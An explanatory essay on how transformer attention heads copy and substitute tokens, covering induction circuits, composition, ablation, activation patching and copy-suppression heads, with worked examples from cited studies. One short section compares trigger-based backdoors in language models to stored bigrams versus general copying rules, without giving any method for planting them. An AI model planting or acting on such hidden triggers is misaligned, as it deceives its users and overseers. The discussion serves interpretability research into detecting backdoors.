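# How transformer attention copies and substitutes tokens, and what this implies for backdoors

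## Attention, copying and tests with new token pairs

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a single symbol. When a text contains the sequence A B and A appears again later, the model tends to predict B. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) traced this behaviour in small models to particular attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. They called the heads that do this induction heads.

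A model could also predict B because B often follows A in ordinary text. "Obama" often follows "Barack", for example, and a model can store that fact in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as a bigram, a statistic about which token follows which. To rule this out, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the random string three times. Stored statistics don't help predict such a string, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses the same kind of test to define an induction head as any head that makes B more likely after "A B … A" in a repeated sequence of completely random tokens.

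### From tokens to predictions

The model first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding by looking up a row in an embedding matrix $W_E$. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and that what a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

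After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of B is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can use the sum to measure how much a single head adds to a single prediction.

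Without any layers, only the embedding's term remains, and the model reduces to the product $W_E W_U$. (Elhage and colleagues write the factors in the opposite order because their vectors are columns.) This product is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. At best, it approximates the logarithm of each bigram's probability. Tokens before the current one can't change its prediction, so a table that favours "Obama" after "Barack" will favour it even if another name has just followed "Barack" five times in the prompt.

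### What one attention head computes

Attention supplies the missing dependence on earlier text. Stack the residual vectors of a text with $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, write the output of one head as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(X W_{QK} X^\top\right) X W_{OV}^\top$$

The product $X W_{QK} X^\top$ is a $T \times T$ grid of scores. Entry $(i,j)$ measures how well the vector at position $j$ matches the one at position $i$, and $W_{QK}$ determines which features count towards a match. Softmax then turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 0, 4 and 0 become weights of about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so a moderate lead in score gives one position nearly all the attention. The factor $X W_{OV}^\top$ contains, for each position, what the head would output if it attended only to that position.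 The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of these vectors, which the layer adds to the residual stream at that position. The short formula omits two details that Ferrando and colleagues include. Position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model divides the scores by the square root of the head's dimension before the softmax.

A head's QK circuit (for query and key) sets its attention weights, and its OV circuit (for output and value) sets what it writes. Elhage and colleagues found that this division causes visible errors in one-layer models. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its output depends on the token it attends to, "keep", and on how strongly it attends to that token, so it cannot match "mind" to "in" and "bay" to "at".

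A single head working on bare embeddings cannot perform induction on random tokens either. When the second A arrives, the vector at B's position contains no information about the A before it, so the QK circuit has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task needs two layers, since a head in the first layer has to add that information to the vector at B's position.

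### Four ways to test for a general rule

"The model generalises to new inputs" can describe very different experiments. A four-letter alphabet is enough to show the differences. In each row below, "repeats of AB" means prompts of the form "A B … A" with the answer B.

| Test | Training data | Test prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | Repeats of AB, BC, CD and DA | A C … A | C |
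| Familiar token in a new role | Repeats of AB, BC, CA and DA | A D … A | D |
| Unseen token | Repeats of AB, BC and CA; D never occurs | A D … A | D |
| Longer repeat or other distribution | Repeats of every two-letter pair, mostly with A and B | C D B A … C D B | A |

In the unseen-pair test, every letter has already served as both cue and answer, and only the combination is new. A model that stored "B follows A" will answer B, while a model with the general rule will answer C. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes induction as a general rule of this kind, which applies the same procedure to any tokens. Its example, an illustration rather than an experimental result, is a head that continues "dog" with "sat" although the two words were never adjacent in training. The random strings used by Elhage and colleagues come close to an unseen-pair test, because a vocabulary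 of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of which are presumably rare or absent in training text. But the experiment did not exclude any particular pair from training, and it also changed the token distribution.

The new-role test is harder because D has occurred as a cue but never as an answer, so the model has been trained to match D but not to output it. If the training loss (the error that training reduces) covers only the final answer, as in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, then D is wrong in every training example, and each update pushes its logit down. A model might find the right position at test time and still fail to output D.

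Transformers can learn to recognise whether two tokens match even if neither occurs in training, but they can fail to output such tokens. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, illustrate recognition with a same-or-different task. The training strings AA and BB carry the label +1, AB and BA the label −1, and the model must then label CC and CD. They proved that a sufficiently wide transformer learns such tasks, given enough varied data. They also proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to output a symbol absent from training, even when the task is only to repeat the input.

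Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found one cause of the failure in the unembedding. No training example rewards the model for telling two unseen tokens apart, and their unembedding vectors drift together. For gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance between the two vectors by at most

$$1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay (which pulls the weights steadily towards zero), $r$ a bound on the length of the final residual vector, and $p$ the highest probability the model assigns to either unseen token on the training data. Once the model fits its data, $p$ becomes tiny, $r^2 p$ falls below $\lambda$, and the distance shrinks at every step. Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse in models with 100 held-out tokens trained with AdamW, a more common training method that their proof does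 not cover. They also saw signs of it among the 99 reserved, unused tokens of the openly released Gemma 3 models. In the many models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the collapse also makes unseen tokens harder to tell apart as inputs.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) tests a related ability by replacing a token's embedding with a random vector. A model passes if it can still complete the task using the structure of the prompt. Very rare tokens fall between random vectors and ordinary tokens, because training has changed their embeddings only a little.

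A test can use a longer repeat or a different token distribution without including any new tokens or token pairs. Song and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens that contained a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. They drew the tokens from an alphabet of 64, some far more common than others. At test time, the segment had 25 tokens and all tokens were equally common. A two-layer model learned to copy under both conditions, while a one-layer model learned little beyond which tokens were frequent. This is good evidence that the two-layer model learned a copying rule that does not depend on token frequency or on one segment length. It is weaker evidence about unseen pairs, because the training data did not exclude any pairs.

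### Copying and substitution

A model copies when it predicts the same token that a head attends to, and substitutes when it predicts a different token related to the attended one. The head can select the position to attend to in the same way in both cases, and the difference is then in how the attended token affects the prediction. For a head that reads bare embeddings, the product $W_E W_{OV}^\top W_U$, which Ferrando and colleagues call the full OV circuit, gives this effect. It is a table with a row for each attended token and a column for each predicted token, and each cell contains the amount by which the head raises or lowers that prediction. A copying head has large values on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, and a substituting head has them elsewhere.

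Some substitutions are fixed in the weights. The vocabulary that Elhage and colleagues used might hold " Ralph", with a leading space, as one token, but split the word into "R" and "alph" where no space precedes it. When the model reaches "R", certain heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues count this as a subtle form of copying, but by the stricter definition it is a substitution. It is the same in every prompt because the table's row for " Ralph" does not change.

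Other substitutions depend on the prompt. After "dog perro, cat gato, house" a capable model continues with "casa", and after "dog chien, cat chat, house" with "maison". The model learns the word pairs in training, but the examples in the prompt determine which language it uses. A fixed row for "house" would favour the same word in both prompts, so information about the target language must reach the prediction another way. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that word-level translation and verbatim copying rely on different heads. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it word for word.

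### Backdoors and the same problem

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a broader property of the text.

A backdoored model's weights might link one exact trigger to one response, much as a bigram table links "Barack" to "Obama", in which case a slightly altered trigger would do nothing. Or the weights might encode a more general rule that also applies to inputs absent from the poisoned training data. Testing the model with the original trigger cannot distinguish these possibilities, just as testing it with "Barack Obama … Barack" cannot distinguish a stored bigram from induction. This is only an analogy so far. Experiments on backdoored models are needed to determine whether copying or substituting heads take part in a backdoor.

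### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes or replaces a component's output while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the logit of B drops when researchers ablate a head on "A B … A", the model was relying on that head for that prompt. The result depends on the replacement. Zero is the simplest value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Researchers also use the component's average over a reference set (mean ablation), its value on another input (resample ablation), or the constant that reduces the model's performance least (optimal ablation). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that the result also depends on the metric and reference data, choices that studies often leave implicit.

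Activation patching inserts an internal value from one run into another. For example, researchers can save a head's output at the last position of a clean prompt, "A B … A", and substitute it for the same head's output in a corrupted prompt, "A C … A". If the prediction changes from C to B, that output is sufficient to carry the identity of the copied token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call patching in this direction denoising. Noising, which puts a corrupted value into the clean run, tests whether the component is necessary. The choice of prompts limits what either method can find. Here A repeats in both prompts, so the experiment will miss a component that only detects the repetition.

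Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$M$ is a measure such as the logit of B minus the logit of C. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour. Values rise above 1 when a patch overshoots the clean behaviour and fall below 0 when it moves the model further away from it.

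Patching and ablation can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose two heads each write enough to produce B. Patching one into the corrupted run restores B, but ablating one in the clean run changes little, because the other remains. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that a component can be sufficient in this way without being necessary. Real models also contain backup heads, which become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a small drop after ablation does not show that the head was unimportant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore sets four conditions for accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect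 carries over to held-out examples.

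## How the induction circuit finds the position to copy from

At the second A in "A B C D E A", an induction head has to attend to B. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then compares the current token, A, with these records and attends to B, where the recorded token is also A.

### Recording the previous token

A previous-token head attends by position, so it needs information about each token's position. Many models add a position embedding, a vector that depends only on the position, to each token's embedding. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a head that matches the embedding of position $t$ with that of position $t-1$ and writes a remapped copy of the token embedding at $t-1$ into position $t$. In the example, position 2 then holds B's embedding and a record of A, position 3 holds C's embedding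 and a record of B, and so on up to position 6, which holds A's embedding and a record of E. The remapping lets the record occupy different directions of the residual stream from the current token's embedding, so later heads can read the two separately.

The same weights must pick out "one position back" from every position in the text. Elhage and colleagues explain how this can work when the position embeddings consist of sine waves. One pair of numbers in the embedding of position $t$ is then $(\cos \omega t, \sin \omega t)$, where $\omega$ is a frequency. Rotating the pair by the angle $-\omega$ turns it into the pair for position $t-1$. If the QK circuit contains that rotation, the score between positions $t$ and $j$ includes the term

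$$\cos\big(\omega(t-1-j)\big)$$

which is largest at $j = t-1$. A single cosine peaks again at regular intervals, but several frequencies added together can leave one clear maximum.

A model with no position embeddings can still implement the circuit with an extra layer. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer construction in which the first layer computes each token's position, the second acts as a previous-token head and the third performs induction. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

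### Matching the record with the current token

The query vector in an attention score comes from the position making a prediction, and the key vector comes from the position it might attend to. In the induction circuit, the query comes from the second A, and the key at B's position comes from a residual vector that already includes the previous-token head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head helps form the keys of another.

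The algebra is short. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the embeddings of A and B, written as rows, and let $P$ be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to the vector it attends to. B's position then holds $e_B + e_A P$. If the query uses only the embedding of A, the induction head's score for B's position is

$$e_A W_{QK}(e_B + e_A P)^\top = e_A W_{QK}\, e_B^\top + e_A W_{QK} P^\top e_A^\top$$

The first term compares A with B itself, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes is largely irrelevant to induction. The last term compares A with the token recorded at B's position, which is also A. At C's position the corresponding term is $e_A W_{QK} P^\top e_B^\top$, which compares A with B. The circuit therefore works if $W_{QK}P^\top$ gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens and low scores to all other pairs, without any stored fact about A being followed by B.

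Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of a two-layer model to see whether its induction heads match tokens with themselves. They used eigenvalues, which measure how far a matrix stretches particular directions and whether it flips them. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the matching matrices of all the induction heads did. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still give some tokens a negative score with themselves.

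K-composition also occurs in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has feed-forward blocks and was trained on ordinary text. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines it between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

### Why two layers are normally needed

The previous-token head must finish before the induction head forms its keys. Adding more heads to a single layer doesn't help, because heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input and can't use each other's output.

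One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in these models attend to earlier tokens that tended to follow the current token in training, and raise the probability of those tokens. On "A B C D E A", such a head favours B only if B is generally likely to follow A, and would favour D instead if D were likelier.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested whether the missing ingredient was really the previous token's presence in the key. The experimenters changed the architecture so that each head $h$ could mix the key at position $j$ with the key one position earlier:

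$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

They called these smeared keys. The parameter $\alpha^h$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range 0 to 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)=1$, the head is an ordinary attention head. When it is 0, the key at B's position is A's key, so a query from the second A matches it directly. The value at that position is still B's, so the head finds B through A and can copy it.

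With smeared keys, one-layer models gained the improvement from earlier context that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models gained it sooner in training. This is good evidence that, in small models, the second layer contributes to induction mainly by shifting the keys by one token. The paper cautions that the evidence is much weaker for large models, which have room for other mechanisms.

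### How sharply the head attends

How much attention a match receives depends on the scores at the other positions too. Suppose that in "A B C D E A" the score is 8 at B and 0 at the other five positions. If $n$ is the number of positions and $s$ the lead of the matching one, the matching position gets the weight

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, B's weight is 2,981/2,986, or about 0.998.

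If the same match occurs in a text of 1,000 positions and the other 999 each score 0, B's weight falls to 2,981/3,980, or about 0.75, and the remaining quarter goes to irrelevant tokens. At 100,000 positions, B's weight would be about 0.03. B would still have nearly 3,000 times the weight of any other single position, but the others combined would have more than thirty times B's weight.

A match that receives nearly all the attention in a short prompt can therefore receive much less in a long one, even if its score stays the same. To restore a weight of 0.998 among 1,000 positions, the lead would have to grow from 8 to about 13.3, and every further tenfold increase in length would add another 2.3. These scores are invented, but a trained head does need some adjustment to keep the weight this high in longer prompts, and it can learn a larger lead or push the scores of irrelevant positions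 below 0.

A near match can lower B's weight as much as a longer text can. If one of the five other positions in the short example scored 7 instead of 0, B's weight would drop to about 0.73, slightly lower than in the text of 1,000 positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that explaining why a head attends to one position may also require explaining why it doesn't attend to the others.

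The attention weights must sum to 1 even when there is no earlier A to match. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head writes little. A moderate fixed score for that token is enough to produce this behaviour. If it scores 4 and the six tokens of the example score 0, it gets about 90 per cent of the attention. When B scores 8, B gets 98 per cent and the start token gets less than 2 per cent.

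### Shifting a position instead of a token

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reports evidence of a different design in GPT-2, which it calls pointer arithmetic. An earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position embedding. The later head rotates that embedding forward by one token and uses the result as its query, which matches the position embedding at B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains both designs step by step and calls the earlier head in pointer arithmetic a duplicate-token head. The two designs compare as follows for "A B C D E A".

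| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
| Where it writes | Position 2 (B) | Position 6 (second A) |
| Where it attends | Position 1, the position just before | Position 1, the earlier copy of A |
| What it copies | The token A | The position 1 |
| What the later head matches | Token A with the record of A | Position 1 + 1 with position 2 |

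Both designs attend to B without relying on a stored link between A and B, so a test on random tokens can't distinguish them. Intervening on the earlier head could distinguish them. Removing that head's output at B's position should disable the K-composition circuit, while removing it at the second A should disable the Q-composition circuit.

Q-composition requires position information that an attention head can copy from one token to another. GPT-2 has this information because it adds a learned position embedding to the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five early heads in the smallest GPT-2 model as positional. However, it analyzes how heads re-encode the current token's own position, while pointer arithmetic needs the position of an earlier copy of that token.

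The models that Elhage and colleagues trained use position signals only to compute queries and keys and never add them to the residual stream. Rotary position encoding, a widely used method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, also keeps these signals out of the residual stream. Such models can't directly use pointer arithmetic. They might reconstruct positions in an early layer, as the three-layer construction does, but that possibility isn't evidence that they use those positions for induction.

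### Matching more than one preceding token

Matching a single token often isn't enough to identify the position to copy from. In "A X B … C X D … A X", X has been followed by both B and D, so a head that matches only X can't distinguish between them. The A before the final X points to B, but to use it, the circuit must record more than one preceding token at each position.

The blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests this in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. The prompts are random tokens in the pattern above, with zero to four shared tokens in place of X. The length in the table includes the distinguishing first token and the answer.

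| Length | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean lead of B in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The model prefers the right answer up to length 5, by a margin that shrinks as the length grows, and fails at length 6. This limit fits the reach of one first-layer head, which spreads its attention over the previous four or five tokens and peaks two tokens back. Its output is a blurred record of those tokens. If the head writes this record at both the final X and the earlier candidates, the induction head can compare the records as well as the single tokens. This comparison uses both K-composition and Q-composition, but here the first-layer head's output adds the identities of recent tokens to the query instead of a position.

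Activation patching supports this account. The post's author changed the last A to C, which made D the correct answer, and then restored individual heads' outputs from the original prompt. At length 3, both the previous-token head and the look-back head mattered. At lengths 4 and 5, the look-back head mattered most, as expected if the distinguishing token lies beyond the previous-token head's reach. A further test suggested that the blurred record contains little information about word order. If so, the head could confuse two passages with the same recent tokens in different orders, but the author considers the result inconclusive.

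Induction heads in a larger model also respond to the surrounding context. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a prompt for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an openly released model with about 1.5 billion weights. One head in layer 15 attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. They then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that each token had been followed by several different tokens earlier in the prompt. One head first attended to all the versions and later concentrated on the one that matched the current passage. Matching on a single token cannot explain this shift. The study measured attention patterns and did not trace which earlier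 heads supply the extra context.

### A correction to the 2021 analysis

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model composed with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. Chris Olah, a co-author, later published a correction on the same page because a bug in a software library had distorted the diagram behind that claim.

The diagram was meant to show how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For keys, the measure was

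$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK} W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the later head and $W_{OV}$ to the earlier one. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. To save computation, the library moved a factor from one end of the matrix product to the other. That is safe for eigenvalues, which it leaves unchanged apart from zeros, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, take

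$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $MN$ has norm 1 and $NM$ has norm 0. The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to the match between an induction head's query and a previous-token head's output, and to filter out other kinds of composition.

The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original paper described the two-head circuit as the minimal design and said that other models use more complex ones. The correction means that the model in the paper's own worked example also uses a more complex circuit.

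### How much the simple account explains

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of the behaviour of induction heads the simple circuit leaves unexplained. They applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. This method tests an account of a circuit by taking the inputs that the account says don't matter to a component and replacing them with their values on an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model's predictions should hardly change.

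The researchers tested two induction heads on ordinary web text, at tokens where induction tends to predict the next token better than bigram statistics do. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised the loss to 0.213. The percentages below show how much of this 0.053 difference each account recovered.

In the simple account, the query comes only from the current token's embedding, the key only from the previous-token head's record of the token just before, and the value (the vector from which the head computes its output) only from the attended token's embedding. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

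| Account | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Last three tokens in queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The simple account did worst on the query. In this model, several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, so they add a transformed copy of the current token's embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads use that copy as well as the embedding itself to form their queries. Three of these first-layer heads also attend to earlier occurrences of the same token. Since first-layer heads take bare embeddings as input, attending to an earlier "Democratic" has the same effect as attending to the current one.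 The researchers captured most of this behaviour by treating the three heads as always attending to the current position.

The last three tokens were included to allow for matches on longer prefixes. The final addition covered places where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. For instance, the tokenizer split the curly apostrophe in "I’ve" into two tokens, and the head at "ve" skipped both and attended to "I".

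In every row, the figure for all three inputs is close to the product of the separate figures. For the simple circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36, so modest errors in the query, key and value compound into a large one. The 35 per cent is not the share of induction that the simple circuit performs, because scrubbing gives the heads misleading information from another text rather than only removing information. The essay *some common confusion about induction heads*, whose author had worked at Redwood, says the two-head circuit is probably still the best short description of these heads. It leaves open whether that description is mostly true with details missing or covers only a small part of what they do.

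According to that essay, passing the random-token test doesn't prove that a head uses the same mechanism, since a head deep in a large model could pass it in another way.

Kamath and colleagues studied attention in one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split its residual vectors into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text, and measured which pairs of features raised an attention score. Their prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended in "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". On the first "Sally" they found a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt", much as the simple circuit predicts. But the heads that carried this information matched first names with the titles that precede them, so they depended on content. The researchers did not analyse the role of position.

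The later heads also matched on meaning. Their scores rose for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the experimenters suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" in the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a similar prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the current token "Mary" matched a feature for "token after Mary", and a match between aunt-or-uncle features contributed separately to the same score. This much larger model therefore still matches on the exact previous token, but it also matches on what kind of thing the token names.

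## How the attended token becomes the prediction

Once an induction head attends to B, it still has to raise the logit of B. The full OV circuit from the first section describes this step. Written for column vectors, it is the matrix

$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Each column now stands for an attended token and each row for a predicted one. From right to left, $W_E$ supplies B's embedding, $W_{OV}$ turns it into the vector that the head writes at the second A, and $W_U$ compares that vector with every token in the vocabulary. If the head gives weight $a_j$ to position $j$, which holds token $x_j$, it adds

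$$\sum_j a_j M_{y x_j}$$

to the logit of token $y$. Two earlier copies of B therefore both contribute to B's logit.

The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling of the residual vector that most models apply before the unembedding. It also assumes that B's position holds only B's embedding. In an induction circuit, that position also holds information about A, which passes through the same OV matrix.

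### Why copying needs a strong diagonal

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines a copying head as one whose output raises the logit of the token it attends to. For an attended token B, this means the diagonal entry $M_{BB}$ must be positive. To make B the prediction, $M_{BB}$ usually also has to exceed the other entries in its column, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

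For example, a head might give all its attention to token B in a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits start out equal. If B's column adds (2, 6, 2, 2) to the logits, B gains a lead of 4 and its probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.95. If the column adds (6, 6, 6, 6), B's logit still rises by 6, but every probability stays at 0.25.

The lead B needs grows with the vocabulary. If the other tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary all have equal logits, a lead of 4 gives B a probability of only about 0.001, and B needs a lead of about 10.8 to reach one half. In ordinary text, the rest of the model has usually made most tokens unlikely already, so a smaller lead can be enough.

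### The eigenvalue copying score

For 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it with its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, as they do for matching in the QK circuit. The eigenvalue copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

and runs from −1 to 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so the numerator is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits.

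The simplest copying head adds 1 to the logit of the attended token and nothing to any other. With four tokens, its matrix is the identity:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{1+1+1+1}{|1|+|1|+|1|+|1|}=1$$

Other four-token heads show what the score does and doesn't detect.

| Effect of attending to a token | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the same token | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
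| Subtracts 1 from the same token | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Adds 1 to the next token (A to B, B to C, C to D, D to A) | 1, i, −1, −i | 0 |
| Adds 1 to all four tokens | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The last head gets a perfect score without changing any prediction. A high score can even hide a substitution. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its score is 1. Yet its first column shows that attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2.

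The score also doesn't depend on scale, so dividing every entry by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't distinguish copying an exact token from promoting a group of tokens. If attending to any plural noun raises the logits of all plural nouns, that contributes a positive eigenvalue, even though the head's output may not identify which noun it attended to.

*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, estimates whether the eigenvalues are mostly positive or mostly negative from the sum of the diagonal, because computing the eigenvalues themselves takes a lot of computation for large models. The sum of the diagonal equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue can mislead this estimate. For example, 10, −1, −1 and −1 add up to 7, although three of the four are negative. The exact calculation can also take much less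 computation than the size of $M$ suggests. $W_{OV}$ is the product of an output matrix $W_O$ and a value matrix $W_V$, and moving $W_U W_O$ from the left end of the full product to the right gives $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $M$, but is only 64 by 64 for a head with 64 dimensions.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads have a strongly negative diagonal, so they lower the logit of the token they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses one in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Unlike an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, this head attends to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is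 about to predict.

McDougall and colleagues checked both parts of this account in the weights. They replaced each token's embedding with the output of the first feed-forward block, which is a more accurate description of what later layers read. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the QK circuit, 95.7 per cent of predicted tokens matched themselves more strongly than they matched any other token.

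They then removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. For everything else they substituted averages. To measure what survived, they used

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions depart from the intact model's. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the divergence with only copy suppression left, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the divergence with the head's whole direct effect on the logits averaged away. On ordinary web text the result was 76.9 per cent. This is unusually broad evidence for the role of a single head, since many circuit studies cover only one type of prompt.

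On repeated random tokens, the same head also lowered the score of the token that induction would predict, and did so more than any other head in the model. A model can therefore contain heads that raise that token's score and heads that lower it on the same prompt, and its prediction depends on the sum of their effects.

Like backup heads, suppressing heads can hide part of an ablation's effect. Suppose a copying head adds 4 to the logit of B, and this prediction triggers a suppressing head that subtracts 1.5. Ablating the copying head removes both the 4 and the suppression, so B's logit falls by only 2.5. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that introduce John and Mary and end just as Mary hands something to the other person. The model completes them with "John", and three heads do most of the copying. When the experimenters ablated those three heads,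 later heads made up for part of the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of that compensation, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest.

It is still unclear why training produces such heads. They may correct overconfidence, since removing the layer-10 head's direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They may instead correct earlier heads that copy too readily. They may also offset a bias towards repeating the current token, which arises when a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. That can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

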